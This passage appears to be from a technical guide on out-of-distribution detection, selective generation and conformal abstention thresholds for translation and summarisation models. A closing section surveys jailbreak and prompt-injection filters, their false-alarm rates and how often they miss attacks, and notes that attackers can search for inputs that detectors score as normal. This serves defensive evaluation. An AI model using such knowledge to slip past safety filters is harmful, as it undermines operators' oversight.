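The averages above leave out the translations that users never receive. In the Catalan test, the divergence from uniform removed 18% of the Spanish and raised the average BLEU of the rest from 59.6 to 63.8. If these are averages over sentences, the rejected Spanish averaged about 40. The Catalan that got through averaged only 22. The filter therefore withheld many usable Spanish translations while returning some much worse Catalan ones.

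A looser threshold keeps part of the benefit while rejecting much less ID text. With 80% of ID text kept, the same score raised mixed BLEU by 11.5 points on changes of language and 1.9 on changes of subject. With 99% kept, the gains were 5.4 and 0.5. For changes of language, the looser threshold gave almost half the gain with a twentieth of the false alarms, although the 99% test had a larger share of OOD text, which probably inflated its gain.

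### Selective generation

Ren and colleagues propose selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and abstains when it predicts low quality, for example by hiding the text or turning off the summary feature for that article. Unlike pure OOD detection, this lets the system answer a strange input that it handles well.

Perplexity is an obvious predictor of quality, because training directly lowers it on reference outputs. To test it, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5, with three ratings per summary. They then computed Kendall's τ between perplexity and the median ratings. For any two summaries, the predictor and the raters either agree or disagree about which is better, and without ties:

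τ = share of pairs in agreement − share of pairs in disagreement

A τ of 0.256 means agreement on about 63% of pairs, and a τ of 0.068 means about 53%, which is little better than guessing. The table reverses the signs of the scores so that a higher τ is better.

| Summaries of | Perplexity | Perplexity and OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (ID) | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.186 | 0.350 |
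| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.168 |
| Chats | 0.068 | 0.237 |
| All four | 0.300 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicts quality less well as the inputs grow stranger. The last column adds the relative Mahalanobis distance of the output. Since the two scores have different scales, Ren and colleagues replace each with its percentile rank and add the ranks:

PR(x) = 100 × (rank of x among N inputs)/N
combined score = PR of perplexity + PR of OOD score

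A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for the OOD score gets a total of 120, and the system abstains on the summaries with the highest totals. With 100 summaries per dataset, each τ has a standard error of about 0.07, so the drop on BBC articles is too small to be meaningful. The gain on CNN and Daily Mail articles is more convincing.

The benefit is less clear for translation. Ren and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEURT, a model trained to predict human judgements by comparing a translation with a reference. Adding the input version of the OOD score raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361 across all the test sets combined, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran test set and from 0.225 to 0.154 on the information technology test set. The OOD score helped identify which kinds of text the model translates badly, but it was less useful for ranking sentences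 of the same kind.

The best detector predicted quality poorly. The classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web text detected CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly, but its τ over all four sets of summaries was only 0.233, compared with 0.336 for the relative distance on the same input vectors. An article that is easy to identify as coming from another publisher can still be easy to summarise.

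Ren and colleagues also tested a linear regression that predicts quality from the scores, which needs quality labels, unlike adding percentile ranks. They trained it on a random tenth of the data, using BLEURT as the quality measure for translations and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference, for summaries. For all summaries together, its τ was 0.422, only slightly higher than the 0.415 from adding ranks. Adding ranks is the better choice for a team with only ID data, which would have no labels from out-of-distribution inputs to train the regression.

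The published ranks come from a list that mixes ID and OOD inputs. A live system would have to rank each new input against its ID calibration sample, and every input stranger than everything in the sample would get the same rank of 100. The combined score could no longer separate moderately strange text from extremely strange text, and its accuracy might differ from the published figures. The team can still use the quantile rule to set a threshold on the combined score, as long as it uses one ID sample to compute the ranks and another to set γ.

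### Quality plotted against abstention

To compare predictors, Ren and colleagues plot a quality-abstention curve. At each abstention rate, they remove that share of outputs, starting with those the predictor rates worst, and average the quality of the rest. Suppose five translations have qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.6. A perfect predictor removes the 0.2 first, which raises the average to 0.7 at 20% abstention, and then the 0.4, which raises it to 0.8 at 40%. A predictor that removes the 0.9 first lowers the average to 0.525.

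Comparisons are fair only at the same abstention rate, because withholding more text usually raises the average quality of the text that gets through. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes the same point about language models that decline to answer questions, and reports the share of questions answered separately from the error rate among the answers.

The combined score had the highest curve at almost every abstention rate for both summaries and translations. For translations, the OOD score alone was better than perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of outputs. A translation service that withholds only 5% would do better with perplexity than with the OOD score, even though perplexity is worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

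The curves also make the failure to detect legal text as OOD look less serious. None of the scores had detected it, but it was the best-translated test set, with an average BLEURT of 0.781 compared with 0.674 for held-out ID text. Filtering by the combined score first removed the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles, which had the lowest-quality translations, and kept legal text until near the end. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, two of the three summaries with the worst combined scores read "All images are copyrighted", and people had given both the lowest possible rating.

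### Choosing γ from costs

If a team can measure quality on ID data, it can choose γ by weighing the harm of a bad output against the harm of withholding an output. For example, suppose people check the translations of 1,000 ordinary Spanish sentences and get the following results, which are invented.

| Anomaly score | Sentences | Bad translations | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
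| Over 2, up to 4 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Over 4, up to 6 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Over 6 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Withholding a translation costs €1, because a person has to translate the sentence instead. Write B for the cost of returning a bad translation. The total cost at a given threshold is:

cost = €1 × sentences rejected + B × bad translations returned

| Threshold | Rejected | Bad translations returned | Cost, B = €2 | Cost, B = €5 | Cost, B = €20 |
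|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87 | €174 | €435 | €1,740 |
| 6 | 50 | 57 | **€164** | €335 | €1,190 |
| 4 | 150 | 32 | €214 | **€310** | €790 |
| 2 | 400 | 12 | €424 | €460 | **€640** |

The best threshold falls as bad translations become more expensive. If a bad translation costs €5, withholding a sentence is worthwhile when the chance that its translation is bad is above 1/5. The top two bands meet that condition, so γ is 4. In general, the system should withhold an output when its chance of being bad exceeds the cost of withholding divided by the cost of a bad output. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

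This method gives a reason to reject 15% of Spanish sentences instead of 5% or 20%, which the quantile rule alone can't do. But the shares in the first table come from Spanish and may not apply to other inputs. Suppose 100 Catalan sentences arrive, 40 of them score 4 or below, and 36 of those 40 get bad translations. At €5 per bad translation, returning all 40 costs €180, while withholding them would have cost €40. The error rate among returned translations rises from 3.8% (32 of 850) to 7.6% (68 of 890).

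The system can also make the opposite mistake. If medical Spanish scores above 4 but only 2% of its translations are bad, the system pays €1 to avoid an expected loss of €0.10. The falling correlations for perplexity show that the relation between a score and quality changes on strange inputs, but we can't measure that change by checking Spanish translations.

A quality predictor tested only on Spanish is least trustworthy on text unlike Spanish, which is the best argument for keeping an OOD detector even when quality is what matters. A cautious team could use two thresholds, withholding an output if its predicted quality is too low or if the input is too unlike the ID sample for the prediction to be reliable. The second threshold would still block some well-translated medical leaflets until the team has checked enough of them to add medical text to the ID sample.

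### Guarantees on the error rate of returned outputs

Recent work on language models sets the threshold to limit errors instead of false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) states the aim as accepting as many outputs as possible while controlling:

error rate among returned outputs = Pr(output is bad, given that a(x) ≤ γ)

The quantile rule needs only ordinary inputs, but this rule also needs a reference answer for each input and a test of whether the output is acceptable.

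Kotte describes a simple version. For each candidate threshold, the team computes the error rate among the n labelled outputs it would return and adds a margin for chance. With 90% confidence, the margin is:

√(ln(20)/(2n))

The threshold passes if the total is at most the target. The team tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, which keeps the guarantee valid despite the repeated tests. In the invented example, the system returns 850 translations at a threshold of 4, and 3.8% of them are bad. Adding the margin of 4.2 percentage points gives a total of 8%, so the threshold passes for a target of 10% but not for 5%. Passing at 5% with the same observed error rate would require nearly 10,000 returned and checked translations, though Kotte also tests methods with smaller margins.

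No threshold can meet a strict target cheaply if the model makes too many mistakes. Let μ be the error rate before filtering, t the target and p the share of outputs returned. At most a share t of the returned outputs are bad, and at worst everything withheld is bad, so μ ≤ tp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives:

share withheld ≥ (μ − t)/(1 − t)

If 20% of translations are bad and the target is 5%, the system must withhold at least 15.8% of all translations. That minimum assumes a score that picks out only bad translations, so the system will normally have to withhold more. Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text. At targets below 20%, the three methods certified only 51, 72 and 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

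The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the labelled ones. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the model's error rate exceeded the target, the fixed threshold failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of 16 cases. This is direct evidence that a threshold certified on ID data can fail on other data, although the tasks were not translation.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study whether a guarantee still holds when the inputs change. Because a system can meet an error limit by answering almost nothing, they also require it to answer a minimum share of the new traffic. They assume that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error on any given input does not, and that no input becomes more common by more than a fixed factor.

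Even under these assumptions, they prove that no method can always certify both guarantees without knowing how much each input's frequency has changed. Their practical version assumes that only the proportions of predefined groups change. This version certified 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 for a version given the exact changes, and neither version violated its guarantees. In a test that moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, the practical version certified no threshold.

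That refusal is useful because the operator learns that the labelled data don't support the promise. For a Spanish translation model, the method could in principle cover a rise in long sentences, because the labelled sample contains some. It couldn't cover Catalan if the sample contains none, because Catalan inputs would break the method's limit on how much more common an input can become.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) updates its abstention rule after launch using partial feedback on the model's answers, so it doesn't need to assume stable traffic. A translation service using this method would need users or reviewers to report whether translations are right, but users who can't read the source language may not notice errors.

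*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of withholding the whole output. For example, a summariser might write "in spring" instead of "on 14 April". For each claim in a labelled calibration sample, the method finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the rewritten claim would be correct. It then sorts these thresholds and picks one using the same formula as the quantile rule for false alarms. The guarantee requires exchangeable claims, so it too may fail on an article unlike those in the sample.

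## Running the detector: rare anomalies, changing traffic and deliberate evasion

A threshold that seems strict in testing can produce mostly false alarms in use, because nearly all live traffic is ordinary. Suppose the Spanish translator receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD. With a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the detector rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs and 80 of the 100 OOD ones. Only about 14% of the 575 rejected inputs are OOD.

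With w for the OOD share of traffic, D for the detection rate and α for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of rejections that are right = wD/(wD + (1 − w)α)

Moving the threshold changes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The first three rows of the table are calculated by assuming that ID and OOD scores are normal with equal variances and that the detection rate is 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last three rows use detection rates that Darrin and colleagues measured for the Rényi divergence from the uniform distribution.

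| Detection rate from | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | OOD inputs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 20% | 95% | 1,980 | 95 | 5% |
| Normal model | 5% | 80% | 495 | 80 | 14% |
| Normal model | 1% | 56% | 99 | 56 | 36% |
| Changes of language | 20% | 83.2% | 1,980 | 83 | 4% |
| Changes of language | 1% | 34.5% | 99 | 35 | 26% |
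| Changes of subject | 1% | 5.5% | 99 | 6 | 5% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, catching all 100 OOD inputs instead of 80 would raise the share of correct rejections only from 14% to 17%. For half the rejections to be correct, the detection rate must be 99 times the false alarm rate, so a detector that catches 80% of OOD inputs needs a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. The problem is hard to see on test sets because they contain far more OOD text. If a quarter of the inputs were OOD, 84% of rejections would be correct with 80% detection and 5% false alarms.

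These numbers should influence how the service handles rejected inputs. If it refuses all 575, 495 ordinary Spanish sentences go untranslated. Showing the translation with a warning does less harm, but about six warnings in seven are false, so readers may learn to ignore them. Sending rejected inputs to a person takes about 19 hours of work a day at two minutes each. Sending them to a slower multilingual model may take the fewest resources. If that model can translate both Spanish and Catalan, a false alarm only adds some computing, and only about 6% of the traffic needs the second model.

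A second check can also remove false alarms. Suppose a language-identification program wrongly flags 1% of Spanish and catches 95% of Catalan. If all the OOD inputs are Catalan and the two checks make independent mistakes, running the program on the 575 rejected inputs leaves about 5 false alarms and 76 correct rejections. In practice, the same short or misspelled sentences may cause errors in both checks. The program would also let through the medical Spanish that the first detector caught.

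### Testing many inputs together

A team that reviews its logs at the end of the day can limit the share of wrong rejections directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs, using their conformal p-values and a target q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call them p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m.
3. Reject the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, accept everything.

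Here is an invented batch of ten inputs, with 999 calibration scores and a q of 10%.

| Rank k | p-value | Cut-off qk/m | At or below cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Reject |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes | Reject |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes | Reject |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | No | Reject |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes | Reject |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No | Accept |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.07 | No | Accept |
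| 8 | 0.520 | 0.08 | No | Accept |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.09 | No | Accept |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | No | Accept |

The largest k that qualifies is 5, so the procedure rejects five inputs, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own cut-off. Each decision depends on the other inputs in the batch. If one input in a batch of ten had a p-value of 0.03 and the rest had p-values above 0.2, the procedure would reject nothing, while a fixed 5% threshold would reject that input.

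The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of rejected inputs that are ID, counting a batch with no rejections as zero. The false alarm rate is instead the share of all ID inputs that are rejected. In a batch with no OOD text, every rejection is wrong, so a 10% limit on the false discovery rate means that at most one such batch in ten has any rejections.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that the limit holds even though the p-values share one calibration sample. Sharing the sample makes the p-values slightly positively dependent, with a correlation of 1/(n + 2) between those of any two ID inputs, but the procedure remains valid under this dependence. Like the guarantee for a single threshold, the limit holds only on average over calibration samples.

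The smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), restricts the procedure severely. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, point out that it can reject nothing if 1/(n + 1) is greater than q. Otherwise, any rejection requires rejecting at least this many inputs at once:

minimum number of rejections = m/((n + 1)q), rounded up

With 20 calibration sentences, ten inputs and a q of 10%, the minimum is 10/2.1, which rounds up to 5. The detector would therefore flag nothing in a batch of three clearly Catalan sentences and seven typical Spanish ones. For a day's 10,000 inputs and 999 calibration sentences, the minimum is 100.

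More calibration data removes this obstacle, but the rarity of OOD inputs remains a problem. Under the normal model in the first table, a detector set to a 10% target would catch only about 13 of the day's 100 OOD inputs, with one or two false alarms. Even this result would require more than 7,000 calibration sentences.

Deng and Fu study replacing each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. This keeps the guarantee and sometimes allows a rejection that was otherwise impossible, but they conclude that it doesn't generally replace a larger calibration sample. Two inputs with the same score can also get different decisions. They show that giving the smallest random numbers to the strangest inputs breaks the guarantee.

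This method suits log review better than immediate decisions, because it needs the full day's batch and a live translator can't hold a sentence that long. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, a Python package that computes the p-values and then applies the batch procedure.

### When ordinary traffic changes

The guarantees so far assume that new ordinary inputs resemble the calibration sample. Suppose a customer starts sending product manuals, which the service is meant to translate. If manuals make up 10% of ordinary traffic and 60% of them score above γ, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%.

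*Continual Calibration* (2026), which studies language models that developers fine-tune repeatedly, bounds such errors by the sum of two terms, one for changes in the model and one for changes in the data. The data term is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, this distance is at most 10%, so the manuals can't raise the false alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points. The model term covers updates to the translator, which may change the scores even if the traffic stays the same, so the team needs to set a new γ for each version.

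Traffic can also become easier, which can hide a rise in missed OOD inputs. Suppose customers send simpler Spanish, so the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, while OOD inputs rise from 100 to 300 a day. If the detector still catches 80% of OOD inputs, it rejects about 580 inputs a day, almost the same as the original 575, but it misses 60 OOD inputs a day instead of 20.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that fixed thresholds with a 10% target had an average false alarm rate of 19.4% across 96 combinations of data and model, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on held-out data from the test distribution averaged 10.0%. The fixed thresholds were set on training data, so part of the gap may come from the low scores of inputs used for fitting rather than from a change in traffic.

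The team can notice such changes by plotting the p-values of each day's traffic. While the traffic resembles the calibration sample, about a tenth of the p-values should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Manuals and Catalan add p-values near 0. Simpler Spanish adds p-values near 1, so the plot would show this change even though the rejection count doesn't.

Another check is to train a classifier to distinguish the calibration sample from recent traffic. If its average error over the two groups is e on held-out data, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 1 − 2e. An error of 40% is therefore evidence of a distance of at least 20%. *VX-One* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, used this method and found weekly distances of at least 15% to 24%. An error near 50% doesn't show that the traffic is unchanged, because a better classifier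 might find a difference.

None of these checks shows whether a change is harmless. Balachandran proves this by comparing two situations that produce identical unlabelled traffic. In one, ordinary inputs have changed, and in the other, a share w of the traffic is OOD and looks like the strangest α of the original ID inputs. A rule that limits false alarms in the first situation can reject at most a share α of the traffic. It makes the same decisions in the second, which gives:

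detection rate ≤ α/(w + α(1 − w))

If α and w are both 5%, the rule can catch at most 51% of the OOD inputs, while a threshold set on the original Spanish would catch them all. A person can usually tell the two situations apart by reading a few of the sentences.

A team without a reviewer can still limit false alarms by rejecting at most a share α(1 − w) of all traffic, where w is the share that is OOD. Even if every rejected input were ID, the false alarm rate would not exceed α. Balachandran's method uses a cautious upper estimate of w and an allowance for chance. It kept false alarms within the 10% target in all 1,695 tested cases where the traffic had changed, but typically caught only 67% as much OOD input as the best threshold set with labels.

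### How recalibration can go wrong

The usual remedy for drift is to recompute γ on a schedule, such as once a month. A team might do this with the inputs that the detector accepted, since these seem to be clean ID data. But the detector has already removed the highest-scoring Spanish from them, so setting γ to accept 95% of what remains makes it stricter each time. After j recalibrations:

false alarm rate = 1 − 0.95^(j+1)

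The table assumes large samples, Spanish scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and no OOD text in the recalibration data. The last column is for Catalan scores with mean 3 and the same standard deviation.

| Recalibrations | γ | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 5.0% | 91% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 9.8% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 14.3% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 18.5% | 98% |
| 12 | 0.03 | 48.7% | 99.9% |

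After a year of monthly updates, the detector rejects almost half of all Spanish, although each update accepted 95% of its own sample. The detection rate also rises, which could make the updates look successful. To avoid rejecting so much Spanish, the team should draw a random sample from all traffic, including rejected inputs, and have a person remove the OOD ones. If nobody removed them, a growing stream of Catalan would gradually raise the threshold.

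Detectors that learn from their own decisions can fail in a similar way. Balachandran tested detectors that keep a store of suspected OOD examples and add the strangest inputs from each new batch. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector adds unusual ID inputs instead, which makes similar ID inputs look more suspicious later. If ρ is the share of the store that is actually ID, the chance that the next addition is also ID is roughly a + bρ. For b below 1, the share settles at:

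ρ = a/(1 − b)

In these experiments b was near 0.95, and at that value an a of only 0.045 leads to a store that is 90% ID. The AUROC fell by 0.163 on average when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. Comparing each candidate for the store with a fixed ID sample kept the share of wrong entries at or below 11.1%.

Training a detector on its own labels can sometimes improve it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies a trained detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The detector caught 98.0% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when it was trained only on the first month of data. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.8%, whether the labels came from people or from the detector itself. The first version was already very accurate, so it probably produced few wrong labels.

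Recalibration also can't fix a poor anomaly score. *VX-One* describes a day of network attacks on which the score was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Refitting the conversion from scores to probabilities with the previous day's labels reduced the error only from 0.553 to 0.526.

### Updating the threshold from human labels

Labels from live traffic make it possible to control the miss rate, which isn't possible with ID data alone. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) proposes a method for doing this. In the paper, ID inputs are the positives, so the "false positives" in the title are missed OOD inputs.

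1. At first, send every input to a person, who labels it as ID or OOD.
2. Estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold from the labelled OOD inputs, and add a margin for chance.
3. Once some threshold has an estimate plus margin below the limit, such as 5%, use the loosest one that does.
4. From then on, a person labels every rejected input and a random share of the accepted ones, and the system keeps updating γ.

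Estimating the miss rate requires labels on accepted inputs, because rejected inputs contain no misses. Vishwakarma and colleagues labelled 20% of accepted inputs, so each OOD input they found there counted as five. For example, if people find 60 Catalan sentences among the rejected inputs and 4 in the labelled fifth of the accepted ones, the detector missed an estimated 20 of 80 Catalan sentences, or 25%.

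How long the system must wait before it can accept anything depends on how rare OOD inputs are. The table gives average results from simulated scores with a 5% limit on misses.

| OOD share of traffic | Inputs before any automatic acceptance | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |

The system needs about 350 OOD examples in every case. Only 1% of the translator's inputs are OOD, so people would have to label about 35,000 inputs, or three and a half days of traffic, to find that many. Labelling a fifth of accepted inputs afterwards would take almost 2,000 more labels a day. Labelling a smaller fraction would be less work, but the estimate would be less stable because each miss would count for more. The method is better suited to medical diagnosis, where an expert can examine every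 doubtful scan, than to cheap translation.

The guarantee assumes that the kinds of OOD input don't change, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested estimating the miss rate from only the most recent OOD labels. Using fewer labels revealed changes sooner but required a larger margin for chance, which made the threshold stricter than necessary. When the estimated miss rate exceeds the limit, a cautious system can discard its labels and send every input to people again.

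A simpler rule adjusts γ slightly after each labelled input. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a similar update for a related problem. To control false alarms, the team could raise γ by 0.095 each time a person labels a rejected input as ID, and lower it by 0.005 each time a person labels an accepted input as ID. These changes balance when 5% of labelled ID inputs are false alarms. The team must label rejected and accepted inputs at the same rate, because labelling mostly rejected inputs would push γ too high.

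### Filters for hostile prompts

Chatbot operators use similar detectors to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the system reads, such as an email). Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested an early version in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Their filter rejected prompts with high perplexity, because automatically generated attacks often contained gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among plainly worded harmful requests, without using gibberish attacks or benign prompts.

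The filter caught almost all the generated attacks that Jain and colleagues tried. But it flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and a version that examined short stretches of text flagged 8.9%. They thought that losing about one ordinary prompt in ten was untenable, and suggested giving flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

Some newer filters set their thresholds on benign data alone. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) fits an anomaly detector to a model's internal activity on benign prompts and uses a quantile of those prompts' scores as the threshold. Its formulas use the same prompts for both steps, so the actual false alarm rate may exceed the target. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for users who send many queries to copy a model. It compares whole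 batches of traffic, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of differences between benign batches, and measures false alarms on separate benign data.

A detector's false alarm rate may be low on a benchmark but higher in live use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that several filters flagged 0.4% to 6.8% of benign prompts. A language model instructed to act as a security analyst caught 93% of hidden instructions, but also flagged 40.6% of ordinary instructions and 91.1% of harmless emails.

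In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the outputs of tools that an AI agent uses, such as calendars and banking systems. An agent carries out a task in several steps, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. The table shows five of the detectors. False alarms are measured at each detector's default threshold, while the last column uses a threshold that flags 1% of benign outputs.

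| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | Benign tool outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. False alarm rates on ordinary text did not reliably predict those on tool outputs, so a team should calibrate on outputs from its own tools. Detection rates were even harder to predict. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in another benchmark, but it had been trained on that benchmark's inputs.

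*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows the same limit with thresholds set on benign prompts. Biswas set the threshold of each of three trained detectors to flag 1% of these prompts, then kept it fixed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. They gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 99% of being safe, so sending borderline scores to a person would have caught few of them.

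Unlike a Catalan customer, an attacker can deliberately search for inputs that the detector scores as normal. The false alarm guarantee still holds for ordinary users, because it doesn't depend on what attackers send. But attackers can lower the detection rate, and Liu treats his own rates as upper bounds because the attacks in his tests were not adapted to any particular detector.
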